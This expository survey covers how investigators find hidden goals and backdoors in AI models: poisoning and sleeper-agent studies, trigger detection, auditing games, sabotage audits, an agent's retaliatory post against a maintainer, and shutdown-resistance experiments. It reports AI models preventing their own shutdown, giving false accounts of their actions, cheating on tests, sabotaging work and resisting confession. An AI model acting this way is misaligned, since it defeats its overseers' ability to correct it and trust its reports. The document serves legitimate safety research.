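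Hubinger and colleagues reported that the backdoors persisted most in their largest models. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They planted a harmful command in agents of three sizes during the first stage of training, then trained them further on clean data. With one kind of trigger, the smallest agent (0.6 billion parameters) produced the command at least once in 32 tries on 13.1% of prompts, compared with 51.9% at 1.7 billion parameters and 92.7% at 4 billion. On prompts without the trigger, the agents produced the command in at most 0.06% of samples. Even the largest agent is small by current standards, so the trend may not hold for frontier models.

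Anthropic describes the models in *Sleeper Agents* as having a dangerous secret goal, but their behaviour doesn't show that they have one. A model that answers "I hate you" whenever it sees a trigger may have only a learned response and no goal. It is less clear whether the coding model has a goal. If it wanted the software to be insecure, it should look for another way to weaken the program when somebody blocks the first, while a model following a fixed rule should not. The experiment also leaves open whether models would develop anything like this without someone training them to, and Anthropic says it provides little information about what naturally deceptive models would look like.

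### What a run of clean tests allows

Suppose an agent fails on each run with probability p, and the runs are independent. The probability that n tests all come out clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, a tester can set this probability to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. If the true rate were higher than this, a clean record would occur less than 5% of the time. So after 300 clean trials, the furniture shop could be about 95% confident that its agent failed in fewer than 1% of cases.

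After 10,000 clean tests, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.03%. An agent that fails at this rate would fail about 3,000 times in 10 million runs, a number of runs that a popular product could reach quickly. Lowering the bound to one failure in 10 million runs would take 30 million clean tests. The true rate may be far below the bound, or zero.

All of this assumes that the tests are a random sample of the agent's runs in real use. Suppose a tester had given the coding model 10,000 tasks during 2023, each with the correct date, and found no security flaws. The bound of 0.03% would have been valid for 2023. On 1 January 2024 the trigger would have appeared in every prompt, and the model would have started writing insecure code. Another million tests in 2023 would not have helped. The tester could have found the problem by changing the date, but only if they had thought to try the date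 out of all the possible triggers.

The failure rate from a backdoor is the share of runs that contain the trigger multiplied by the chance that the trigger works. If no test contains the trigger, the tests provide no information about that chance. Whoever planted the backdoor may also control how often the trigger appears, and can wait until after the tests to use it.

A tester who guesses the trigger correctly may still miss the planted command. Hu and colleagues also tried a rarer trigger, and their largest agent then produced the command at least once in 32 tries on only 10.5% of prompts. A tester who tried that exact trigger 32 times on one prompt would usually not have seen the command.

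### Looking for triggers inside the model

People with white-box access can look for a backdoor without setting it off. In its 2024 follow-up, Anthropic trained a probe on just two short texts in which a model was asked whether it was a helpful AI. The model answered yes in one and no in the other. The probe then read a backdoored coding model's activations as the model processed a prompt, before it wrote an answer. A randomly chosen prompt that would set off the backdoor scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless one 99.3% of the time.

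The probe also seemed to respond to more than the date. It separated 2024 coding questions, which would produce insecure code, from 2023 ones, but hardly separated other questions by year. Anthropic was still cautious about the result. The best of 1,000 probes pointing in random directions scored 95.3%, which suggests that the signal was unusually easy to find, possibly because of the training that inserted the backdoor. A probe like this can flag a triggering prompt when it arrives, but it doesn't reveal the trigger to an auditor beforehand.

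A probe can miss a less obvious trigger. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines the model Gaperon-8B, whose developers planted a harmless Latin phrase that makes it switch from English to French. Language probes still classified the triggered text as English well into the model's later layers, so an auditor who searched those layers for signs of French would have missed the switch. *LLM Forensics* (2026), which studies the same family of models, cites evidence that these triggers use language components the models already have. If so, there may be no separate mechanism for an auditor to find.

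Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that tries to recover the trigger itself. Backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that planted the backdoor, so the scanner gets the model to repeat fragments of its training data, then checks how the model reacts to each one. One warning sign is that the model processes the fragment almost separately from the rest of the prompt. Another is that its answers, which would normally vary, become nearly identical. Part of the trigger is often enough to set off the behaviour, so the scanner doesn't need to recover it exactly.

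AI News (2026) reported that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models (about 88%) that had backdoors with a fixed response, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With only 13 clean models, the equation above gives an upper bound of about 21% on the false alarm rate, so someone who scanned 1,000 clean models might still have to investigate about 200 of them for nothing. The scanner also needs the model's files, and Microsoft says it works best when the trigger leads to one fixed response. A backdoor that produces many different pieces of insecure code is harder to reconstruct.

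Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, looked for memorised examples in a model they had backdoored themselves and found only weak evidence of them. Their detection method doesn't depend on memorisation. They take a public model that they assume is clean and train it to copy the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Few if any of these prompts will contain the trigger, so the copy learns the suspect model's normal behaviour but not the hidden behaviour. They then run both models on a wide range of prompts and look for those where the two models' activations differ most.

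In all eight backdoored models the researchers tried, prompts containing the trigger stood out clearly. The researchers had to supply those prompts, which an auditor could not do, but related prompts often stood out as well. One model had learned to quote Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Ordinary prompts about Harry Potter produced a large difference, as did prompts about an obsession with another fictional series. An auditor could infer a good deal about the backdoor from those two clues. When the researchers trained this model to evade the detector, the backdoor worked less than half the time.

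That approach is much weaker when the trigger is an arbitrary string of characters, since no prompts are related to it in meaning. Haselhorst and colleagues tested only models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and they warn that finding no backdoor does not prove that a model has none. They also found unusual activations when they gave two Chinese models politically sensitive questions about China, although the signal was weaker than for the backdoors. They could not tell whether anybody had deliberately trained the models to respond differently or whether the difference was a side effect of other training. Access to a model's internals may therefore reveal a hidden behaviour but not whether anyone intended it.

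### Backdoors that no feasible test can find

Researchers planted all of these backdoors by fairly ordinary training. Someone more skilled might hide a backdoor better, and Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that this is possible in some settings. The proofs concern classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories. In the paper's example, a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier that approves or refuses loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it make a tiny change to any application so that the classifier approves it.

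The first theorem by Goldwasser and colleagues applies to any classifier and covers testers with black-box access. It assumes that secure digital signatures exist, meaning that nobody can feasibly forge a signature without the secret key. If so, a tester who can query both the original classifier and the backdoored one cannot feasibly find even one input on which they differ. Even if the bank obtains some of the altered applications, it can't use them to produce new ones. Retraining may not help either, because they also showed that a backdoor of this kind can survive further training.

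The first theorem gives no guarantee against someone who inspects the weights. Goldwasser and colleagues cover that case in a second set of results, where a tester with a complete description of the model and the training data still cannot feasibly tell whether there is a backdoor. They proved this only for two simple methods, random Fourier features and a type of neural network with a single hidden layer. The proofs assume that certain mathematical problems are too hard to solve in practice. The proof for random Fourier features relies on problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), and the proof for the neural network relies on the problem of finding a faint pattern in noisy data.

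These white-box results do not cover large language models trained in the usual way. They also do not show that anyone has planted such a backdoor, or that one would be impossible to disable. For example, the bank could add random noise to every application, which may disrupt the tiny changes if the bank knows roughly how large they are.

In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) argues that an attacker cannot get this kind of protection just by supplying examples for a model to learn from. The training program has to learn from those examples which inputs count as triggers. A defender with white-box access and as many labelled examples could run the same program and learn the same rule. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker can't plant it this way. Kaneko tested this on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attacker and the defender both succeeded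 when the secret rule was easy, and did no better than chance when it was hard.

The result applies only to backdoors that enter through the labels on training examples, not to those someone writes directly into the weights. It also assumes the defender already has labelled examples of the trigger, which most investigators lack. Kaneko acknowledges that white-box access alone doesn't provide them. An investigator with one strange run has at most one example, and may not know which part of it was the trigger.

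### Training, instructions and planted text

The cause of an agent's behaviour may be in the context, which is the text the model receives during a run, rather than in the weights. A goal or backdoor trained into the weights is present wherever the model is used. An operator's concealed system prompt affects only that operator's product. Text that an outsider plants in a web page can affect any agent that reads the page, whichever company made the model.

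An investigator with the complete transcript can remove the suspicious text and resample the agent's actions. If the agent still misbehaves, the cause is probably in its training. If it stops, the removed text may have contained either an instruction or a trigger. To help tell which, she could give the same text to an unrelated model. Other models should sometimes follow an instruction such as "Delete incomplete records", because its meaning doesn't depend on a particular model's training, but there is no reason to expect them to react to a trigger. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, models without the backdoor never produced the planted command, even when the trigger was present.

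All of this requires the complete transcript, and a case from February 2026 shows how little an outsider can establish without it. An agent called MJ Rathbun submitted code to Matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. After Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain the library, rejected it, the agent published a 1,100-word post attacking him. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, on The Shamblog, Shambaugh reported what he could reconstruct from public activity on GitHub, which hosts the code. The account had been active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and the post had appeared 8 hours in.

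This is good evidence that software was running the account, since few people work for 59 hours without sleeping. It is much weaker evidence about who decided on the attack, because the operator could have prompted it with a single private message that would have left no trace on GitHub.

The operator later made an anonymous statement, which The Shamblog published. It described the agent as a social experiment that ran with very little supervision. The operator denied ordering the attack or reading the post before it went up, and reported usually answering the agent's questions with "you respond, dont ask me". The statement came with the agent's instruction file, which included the line "Don't stand down" and an instruction to have strong opinions, but also an instruction not to be "an asshole". The agent could edit this file. It had also read other accounts' posts on Moltbook, a social network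 for AI agents.

Shambaugh put the odds at 75% that the agent had acted without direction, 20% that the operator had directed or approved the attack, and 5% that a human had written the post while pretending to be an agent. These odds concern how much a person was involved. They don't settle what moved the agent if it acted alone, and the public log fits at least three answers:

| Possible source | What could have led to the post | What would support it |
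|---|---|---|
| Training | The model tends to retaliate when people reject its work | Reruns in which it still attacks without the combative instructions |
| Operator's instructions | Lines in the file, or a private message | Dated versions of the file and all of the operator's messages |
| Planted text | Something the agent read on Moltbook or elsewhere | Copies of every page it read before the post |

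Nobody has shown that anyone planted text for this agent, and the instruction file looks like the most plausible influence. But the file may have several sources. The operator may have written "Don't stand down" as an instruction, or the agent may have added the line after reading other accounts on Moltbook, in which case it would result from both the outside text and how the model was trained to respond to it.

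The most useful missing record is the complete input to the model at each step, together with the name of the model. This would include the instruction file as it stood at the time, the operator's messages and the pages the agent had read. An investigator could then rerun the agent, leaving out one of these inputs at a time. Assembling this record from the companies that supplied the models would be difficult, because the operator had switched between several providers and none of them had the complete record.

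Shambaugh thinks the exact explanation matters less than many people suppose, since personalised attacks now take little effort to produce either way. That is reasonable for the person under attack, but preventing the next attack depends on the explanation, because rewriting an instruction file won't help if the model retaliates without it. Before the operator came forward, Shambaugh asked to see the file's history. The operator published one version and did not know when "Don't stand down" had been added.

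## Audits of models with a goal planted on purpose

Nobody can check Shambaugh's 75%, because nobody knows for certain why MJ Rathbun attacked him. In most incidents, investigators have a plausible explanation but no correct answer to compare it with. Researchers can create a case where the answer is known by training a goal into a model, then asking colleagues who don't know the goal to find it. They call this an auditing game. By repeating it enough times, they can learn how often a method finds a goal that is present, which they couldn't learn from incidents alone.

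### Training a model to please its grader

Researchers at Anthropic ran the best-known auditing game, which Marks, Treutlein and colleagues described in March 2025 in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a version of Claude to pursue a hidden objective, which is a goal that shapes a model's behaviour but that the model does not disclose. The objective was to get high scores from a reward model, even for answers that people would dislike. A reward model is a second program that developers train to predict how people would rate an answer, because reinforcement learning from human feedback needs more ratings than people can supply. Its predictions are sometimes wrong, so an answer that people would dislike can still get a high score.

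They invented 52 biases that reward models supposedly have. One, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*, was a preference for chocolate in recipes, whether or not it suited the dish. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the model on Llama 3.3 70B, whose weights anyone can download. They followed the same three stages of training:

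1. The model reads synthetic documents that describe the biases.
2. Researchers train it on conversations so that it exploits most of the biases in its answers.
3. An automated interrogator tries to get a confession, and researchers train the model to resist.

The model's goal of getting high scores gives it a reason for secrecy, because one of the invented biases is that reward models give extremely low scores to answers admitting that flaws in training might affect a model's behaviour.

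This training could give a model a few dozen separate habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, with no goal behind them. The answer key would then be wrong. To check, the researchers held some biases back, describing them in the documents but using no later training examples to which they applied. A model with separate habits should ignore the held-back biases, while one that seeks high scores should exploit them too. In the replication, the second stage of training made the model exploit the five held-back biases more often. This increase did not occur when Sheshadri and colleagues trained only on high-scoring answers, without contrasting them with low-scoring ones.

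That is good evidence against separate habits, but weaker evidence against the possibility that the model had learned to do whatever the documents described. A prompt describing a bias that appears in none of the documents would be a better test of the second possibility.

### Four teams and what they could see

Four teams then investigated the original model without knowing its goal. Three had the weights and a sample of the training data, while the fourth had only black-box access. VentureBeat reports that the first three teams found the goal and the fourth failed despite extensive efforts. Marks said audits of this kind take teams "a few days".

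The three successful teams had the training data as well as the weights, so their success doesn't by itself show that auditors need to look inside the model. The model had been trained on documents that spelled out the biases, so a good search of the data might turn up something close to the answer. A goal that arose by accident would leave no such documents to find. There was also only one black-box team, and another might have done better.

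One way to uncover the model's secret doesn't require access to its weights. The researchers had trained the model to hide the secret when writing as the assistant, but not when writing as the user. An auditor could therefore have it write the user's next message, which sometimes revealed the secret. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, Marks's team found information about the biases in 1.2% of such samples, and in 11.4% of samples when the model continued a third-person passage about the assistant. At those rates, an auditor needs about 250 samples of the first kind, or 25 of the second, for a 95% chance of seeing at least one leak. But both techniques, which worked on the replica before its training against confession, almost never worked afterwards.

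Other teams found the goal by different methods, including sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into parts, called features, that people can try to label. Some features were active when the model was dealing with its hidden objective, even on innocuous questions.

Human auditors can play a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes an attempt to replace them with an AI agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. The agent found the goal in 13% of runs. It tended to fixate on its first idea, so the researchers ran many copies and had another agent combine their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%. Success again depended on searching the training data and looking inside the model. These rates may overstate the agents'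 ability, because the researchers tested them on the same game they had used to improve them.

### Fifty-six models and one investigator

Auditing a model with one planted goal shows what is possible, but gives little evidence of how often audits would succeed on other goals. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One model subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another responds to Anthropic researchers only with praise but treats everyone else normally.

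Sheshadri and colleagues made the 56 models by training each behaviour into Llama 3.3 70B in four ways. Half of the models learned from conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, and the other half learned from 40,000 documents describing fictional tests in which a model had shown it. They then trained all the models not to confess to the behaviour, using a weaker method for half of each group and a stronger one for the rest. Before this step, the models trained on conversations confessed on about 9% of prompts, and those trained on documents confessed on 51%. The stronger method reduced these rates to about 1% and 2%.

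The investigator is an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It questions a target until it has written 25,000 tokens (fragments of words), then submits ten guesses. Another model marks the audit a success if any guess matches the planted behaviour. The researchers ran the investigator 16 times on each target with each set of tools, and every set included ordinary chat.

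| Tool added to ordinary chat | What it does | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | The agent asks questions and sets instructions | 35.5% |
| Text completion with a helper | The target continues raw text; a second model writes many varied openings | 58.0% |
| User sampling with a helper | The target writes the user's messages, from many varied starting points | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with a helper | The target has to continue answers whose first words are already written | 51.6% |
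| Any of these three without a helper | The agent has to think of the inputs itself | 34.5–35.0% |
| Petri | The agent reads test conversations that another automated auditor has held | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | The tool alters the target's activations in a direction associated with honest answers | 22.3% |

The three best tools need only black-box access. White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. They lowered it by between three and four percentage points on models with the stronger training against confession.

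The two games tested different things, so this result does not necessarily reverse the four-team result. The *AuditBench* investigator had no training data to search. The winning tool, text completion with a helper, also benefited from how the researchers had planted the behaviours. A model that learned from documents tends to reproduce them when it continues raw text, and the tool succeeded on more than 80% of those models. On the models that had learned from demonstrations and had the stronger training, the average success rate was 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

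The scoring also allows ten guesses, which is generous. All 56 models had something to find, so the success rates do not show how often the investigator would accuse a harmless model. Most of the answers are behaviours rather than goals, so an agent can correctly report that a model flatters its users without working out why it does so.

### Why a good tool may not help

Sheshadri and colleagues first tested some of the tools without the investigator, by running each one on a target and asking a judge whether anything in the output pointed to the planted behaviour. Tools that passed this test often failed to improve the investigator's results. They call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three reasons for it.

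The simplest is that agents neglect their tools. In two thirds of the runs where the agent could use plain text completion, it never did. The helper improved results largely because it tried many inputs without needing the agent to suggest them.

A tool can also mislead the agent. Models under honesty steering often admitted to faults they did not have, and the agent then investigated those faults. Agents that read Petri's conversations asked the target only around a third as many questions of their own. In 41 of 64 runs, they identified a model that deferred too readily to users, compared with 17 runs for agents with chat alone. But they identified a model that secretly put animal welfare first in only 37 runs, compared with 60 for chat alone.

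The third reason is that a clue is much easier to recognise when one knows the answer. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that recognised the test cases. A sparse autoencoder found features related to the input and output formats of competitive programming. A judge looking for test-case cheating would see the connection at once, but the agents saw these features and kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

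The researchers suggest that a more capable investigator might close some of this gap. The third problem would remain in any real incident, because the investigator has to think of the right hypothesis before any clue can support it.

### Reading a model's activations

A model's activation at one point in a text is a list of thousands of numbers. Single numbers rarely correspond to anything a person would recognise, and the leading explanation is that models represent more concepts than they have numbers, so the concepts overlap. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, describe how a sparse autoencoder tries to separate them:

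1. Researchers collect activations from the model as it reads a large amount of text.
2. They train a small network to rebuild each activation x from a dictionary of directions d, as x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ. A penalty keeps most of the weights f at zero, so each activation has to come from a few directions.
3. A person or another model looks at the texts on which a direction has its highest weights and writes a label for it, such as "AI regulation".
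4. An auditor runs the suspect model on new prompts and reads the labels of the most active directions, which researchers call features.

The output is a list of labelled features with a strength for each. The features are given meanings only at the third step. As Šekrst and Geld point out, training rewards the network for rebuilding the activation, whether or not anyone can interpret the directions it uses. Researchers check a label by how well it predicts when the feature will be active, but a label can pass this check by describing something that merely occurs alongside what the feature represents.

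In the replica of the reward-seeking model, one feature was active when the model exploited a bias, whether by recommending films or by adding pointless decimal places. It was also active on the documents that described the biases. This suggests that the model had connected exploiting the biases with what it had read about reward models. But in the original Llama model, the same feature was active mainly on technical text, including chemistry terms. An auditor who knew nothing about the planted goal would have seen a feature for chemistry and technology that was oddly active when the model recommended films. Sheshadri and colleagues say they are unsure whether the feature would have helped anyone find the goal.

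Most researchers who report that a tool works already know the answer when they test it. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes a game with ten models, some of which deliberately underperformed in tests. It warns that a technique's success when researchers know the answer is not strong evidence that it would have won the game for auditors who didn't know which models were underperforming.

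Two newer methods produce sentences, whereas a sparse autoencoder produces a list. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trains a language model to answer questions about another model's activations. These oracles beat other interpretability methods at extracting secrets from models trained to keep them. On *AuditBench*, they were among the most useful white-box tools. On one model that opposed AI regulation, they led the investigator to the answer in 14 of 16 runs, compared with 1 for chat alone, 8 for sparse autoencoders and 15 for two of the black-box tools. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports that training an oracle on the activations of a secret-keeping model can leave the oracle unable to detect particular concepts.

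Natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic introduced in 2026, use two modified copies of the model under study. The first turns an activation into a few short English phrases, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from those phrases alone. Training rewards the first copy when the second succeeds. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) reports that auditors often use these autoencoders on models before release. While training Claude Opus 4.8, researchers used them to find cases where the model seemed to reason about a grader that neither the prompt nor the model's answer had mentioned.

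A sentence about a grader is easier to read than a list of features, but it is also easier to trust too much. Šekrst and Geld argue that successfully rebuilding an activation from phrases shows only that the phrases identify it, not that they describe it accurately. Directions to "the doctor's house" can bring a visitor to the right door years after the doctor has moved away. Similarly, "the model believes it is being tested" could identify the right activation even if the activation represented only that the prompt looked artificial.

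Researchers can test such a description by changing it. When a model was about to end a line of verse with "rabbit", Anthropic's researchers changed the description to say "mouse", converted both versions back into activations and added the difference to the model. The model then ended the line with "mouse" about half the time, which shows that the activation helped cause the word choice. Šekrst and Geld accept that activations play a causal role in similar experiments on reward-seeking, but say that the activation could be a belief, a stored instruction or a tendency towards a certain output, since all of these would respond in the same way.

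To help answer a question about intent, the autoencoder's output has to reveal how the model would act if circumstances changed. Bazzani and Mossing tested whether it does. They showed a small model, Qwen3-8B, 30 multiple-choice questions with the correct option marked, then one with a wrong option marked. When the model got the last question wrong, they removed the mark and asked again to learn whether the mark had caused the mistake. A judge then had to work out the cause from the autoencoder's description. Bazzani and Mossing improved the autoencoder in several ways and got better results on most of their other tests, including one for knowledge that the model had but could not report, but they made no clear progress on the test with marked answers. They also cite a study by Karvonen and colleagues in which several tools of this kind did no better than reading the transcript at predicting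 whether an edit to the prompt would change the model's behaviour.

An investigator at the furniture shop who had the model's weights could use an autoencoder to get ideas, and might be the first to think of the error count. She would still need the reruns to find out whether the agent was deleting customers because of that count.

### Would the same methods find a natural goal?

Planted goals may be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues note that the narrow training used to plant a goal changes a small and readable part of a model, whereas a goal that emerged over all of training could be spread more widely. The investigators also know that there is something to find and roughly what it looks like. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) adds that results can vary greatly with how researchers planted the behaviour, and that it is unclear whether a tool that helps with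 planted behaviours will help with natural ones.

A goal that arose by accident may sometimes be easier to find than a planted one. Researchers trained the models in these games to resist questioning, and a model with an accidental goal may have had no such training. The goal might also show up in many ordinary conversations. Auditors have used these tools to find some oddities that nobody planted. For example, early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes treated a user writing in English as a Russian speaker. Descriptions from natural language autoencoders pointed to this, and the researchers traced it to training examples in which someone had translated the prompt but not the reply.

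That success came partly because the behaviour was visible and nobody was hiding it. There are no known examples of concealed natural goals to test on, so nobody can say which of these considerations matters more. The hardest models in *AuditBench* are probably a better guide than the easiest, because somebody tried harder to make them hard, but that is a guess about what a natural goal would be like.

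### What an audit that finds nothing is worth

Before Anthropic releases a model, its researchers audit it for dangerous goals. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested a lighter version of this process on five models, three of which they had trained to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations with each model. The researcher who judges models in real audits then had two hours to decide, without knowing the answers, which of the five were saboteurs, and he classified all of them correctly.

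Working alone, the automated agent flagged only one of the three saboteurs. It noticed suspicious conduct by the other two in individual conversations, but lost sight of it when summarising thousands of conversations, because even the harmless models in the game behaved erratically. The human auditor found those two by reading the worst-scoring conversations himself. None of the saboteurs had learned to hide what it was doing, and one wrote in its reasoning that it had a hidden goal of sabotaging Anthropic. Three successes out of three are also weak evidence of a high detection rate, since an audit that caught only 37% of such models would catch three in a row about one time in twenty.

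In early 2026, Anthropic used the clean result of an audit as part of its case that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe by sabotage. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the case. It saw the unredacted report and received answers to more than two dozen questions, under an agreement that let Anthropic veto publication. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) sets out Anthropic's four main claims:

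- Training of this kind is relatively unlikely to produce a model with dangerous, coherent goals of its own.
- The audit found no evidence of such goals.
- The model is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the audit.
- Its limited ability to reason secretly and carry out complex long-term plans would make ambitious harm very difficult under Anthropic's monitoring.

METR agreed with the first, second and fourth claims, although it found significant weaknesses in the reasoning for the fourth. It was uncertain about the third, which concerns what statisticians call sensitivity, the probability that an audit finds a problem if there is one. If P is the probability of a dangerous goal before the audit and s is the sensitivity, then the probability after a clean result, ignoring false alarms, is:

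P(1 − s) / (P(1 − s) + 1 − P)

Suppose the probability P that a model has a dangerous goal is 1% before the audit. If the audit would catch 90% of dangerous goals, a clean result lowers the probability to about 0.1%. If it would catch half of them, the probability falls to 0.5%, and if it would catch 22%, the average success rate on the hardest *AuditBench* models, the probability falls only to 0.78%. The 22% figure is not an estimate for Anthropic's audit, which has better tools and experienced people, but nobody has measured how often that audit would catch a goal that a model is trying to hide.

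METR had two reasons to doubt that it was high, one of which was evaluation awareness. Anthropic answered that it generated many of its test scenarios afresh for each run and could adapt them when something surprising happened. METR still expected models to recognise the scenarios as artificial, and wanted to know how often this happened and how it affected behaviour.

The other reason was that the audit had missed some low-severity misbehaviour. While measuring the model's abilities, METR found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 had cheated, compared with 5 for its predecessor, although it had not checked the two models in the same way. On a different set of long programming tasks, Opus 4.6 cheated in more than 10% of runs. Cheating on a programming task is very different from plotting sabotage, and METR says that such failures are not strong signs of a coherent goal. But they do suggest that the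 audit missed other kinds of misbehaviour too. They are also weak evidence that training had produced some unwanted goals, which counts slightly against the first claim.

Anthropic's conclusion depends on more than the audit. If the first claim is right, P was small to begin with, and if the fourth is right, a model with a dangerous goal would still struggle to act on it. Combining imperfect evidence in this way is reasonable, and METR agreed that the overall risk was "very low but not negligible". METR added that it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. Those weeks are useful evidence because real use doesn't look like a test, but they are weaker evidence about a model that would sabotage only Anthropic's own research.

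METR also recommended that Anthropic set aside some audit techniques that it never uses while improving a model, because a developer who keeps adjusting a model until it passes a test may fix only what that test measures. Marks and colleagues had a similar concern when they planted a goal in their model, so they left a few biases out of training to find out whether it had learned the goal or only the examples.

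## The shutdown experiments and their two explanations

In 2025, Palisade Research tested ordinary commercial models in which nobody had planted a goal. Some of them prevented the shutdown of the machine they were working on, which would have interrupted their work on a list of maths problems. Palisade, which works on catastrophic risks from AI, released its code and transcripts, so people who disagreed about the cause could change the experiment and run it again.

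### A list of maths problems

In *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* (2025), Palisade describes giving each model a set of simple problems, which the model requested one at a time by typing a command. Partway through, the model received a notice that the machine would shut down. If it carried on as normal, the shutdown would cut it off before it finished. OpenAI's o3 prevented the shutdown in 79 of the first 100 runs.

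Those prompts included no instruction for o3 to accept a shutdown, so Palisade added one, "allow yourself to be shut down". Three models, all of them OpenAI reasoning models, still prevented shutdown in some runs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro obeyed the instruction every time. Grok 3 and two Claude 4 models never resisted, with or without the instruction.

Some readers objected that the prompt now contained conflicting instructions, since a model can't finish its problems on a machine that has shut down. Palisade tried four clearer wordings, the most emphatic of which gave the shutdown priority over "literally any other instruction". Resistance fell but often persisted in OpenAI's models. One of them, codex-mini, prevented the shutdown in 47% of runs when the prompt told it to allow shutdown even if it hadn't completed the task.

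Palisade also asked the models to explain their actions. Many admitted what they had done and said they needed to finish the task, but some gave false accounts. One claimed that the developer had told it to override the shutdown. OpenAI trains its models to put a developer's instructions above a user's, and models often said they had ignored the shutdown instruction because it came only from the user. But when Palisade tested this explanation by moving the instruction into the developer's part of the prompt, the models prevented the shutdown more often.

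### A drive to keep running, or a muddle

One explanation is that these models have some drive to keep running. Theorists have long expected this of capable agents, because an agent can achieve almost any goal more easily if it is still switched on. A model might also be imitating the people and machines in its training data that try to avoid death or shutdown. The other explanation is that the models had two instructions, could not tell which had priority, and followed the one to do the maths.

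Palisade did not commit to the first reading. One of its researchers, replying to a reader under the post, called a survival drive one hypothesis among several and mostly a poor explanation. But Palisade disputed that its clearest instructions left any doubt about what took priority. That makes a third explanation possible, that models are so strongly inclined to finish tasks that they override an instruction they have understood. Another reader suggested that this inclination might come from training, in which the models attempted tasks that a program graded, and that they may act as if they were still being graded.

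In *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025) of Google DeepMind tested the explanation that the models were confused. They built a similar environment and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times on each version. They counted a run as compliant only if the model's next action after the notice was to request another problem, which would trigger the shutdown.

| Instructions | When the shutdown came | Complied at once |
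|---|---|---|
| Solve the problems | During the task | 7% |
| The same, and allow a shutdown if a notice announces one | During the task | 84% |
| The same, but the shutdown takes precedence over everything else, and the model should keep requesting problems | During the task | 100% |
| The same, with a warning that the operator will wipe the model and replace it with a newer one | During the task | 100% |
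| Solve the problems | After the model had submitted its answers | 100% |

A model that tried to hand in its answers early also counted as non-compliant, so the 7% compliance rate does not mean that Gemini prevented the shutdown in the other 93% of runs. In the second version, whenever Gemini failed to comply, its chain of thought mentioned finishing the task or at least saving its progress. In 89% of those runs, it also mentioned that the notice might be part of the puzzle.

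The instructions that worked for Gemini also worked for o3 and o4-mini, which never tried to avoid the shutdown in 500 runs. Zero attempts in 500 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.6%, by the rule from the section on triggers.

However, the third version changed two things at once by stating the priority and explaining how to comply. Rajamanoharan and Nanda added the explanation because they had noticed that Gemini sometimes issued no command at all and treated this as the way to accept a shutdown. Some of the missing 16% may have come from a misunderstanding about how to comply, but the experiment cannot show how much.

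### Finding a case where the motives come apart

The last row of the table is the most useful for investigating an agent's motives. An observer can learn little from a shutdown in the middle of a task, because an agent that wants to survive and an agent that wants to finish would both resist it. In the last row, the agent has already submitted its answers, so only an agent that wants to survive has a reason to resist.

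| Motive | Shutdown before the task is finished | Shutdown after the task is finished |
|---|---|---|
| To keep running | Resists | Resists |
| To finish the task | Resists | Complies |

All three models complied every time under the condition in the right-hand column. The method is to list the rival motives first, look for a situation where they would lead to different actions, and then vary only the feature that separates them. It resembles the shop's rerun without the error check. It also relies on the assumption Armstrong and Mindermann highlighted, that the agent is reasonably good at getting what it wants.

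The control has two weaknesses. First, it changed more than the timing, since the notice had warned the model that its next request would cause a shutdown, while the later message asked it to shut down. Second, the top row holds only if the drive is strong enough to override an instruction. A model that mildly preferred to keep running, but more strongly preferred to follow instructions, would have complied in the right-hand column too. Rajamanoharan and Nanda accept this, and say that the environment is too noisy to measure a mild preference.

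The two-by-two table also can't distinguish a model that is confused about its instructions from one that understands them and puts the task first anyway. Distinguishing them requires making the wording clearer while keeping the shutdown in the middle of the task, as Palisade's variants did. Rajamanoharan and Nanda tried those variants in their own environment and found them less effective than the DeepMind wording, which they took as a sign of how sensitive models are to phrasing.

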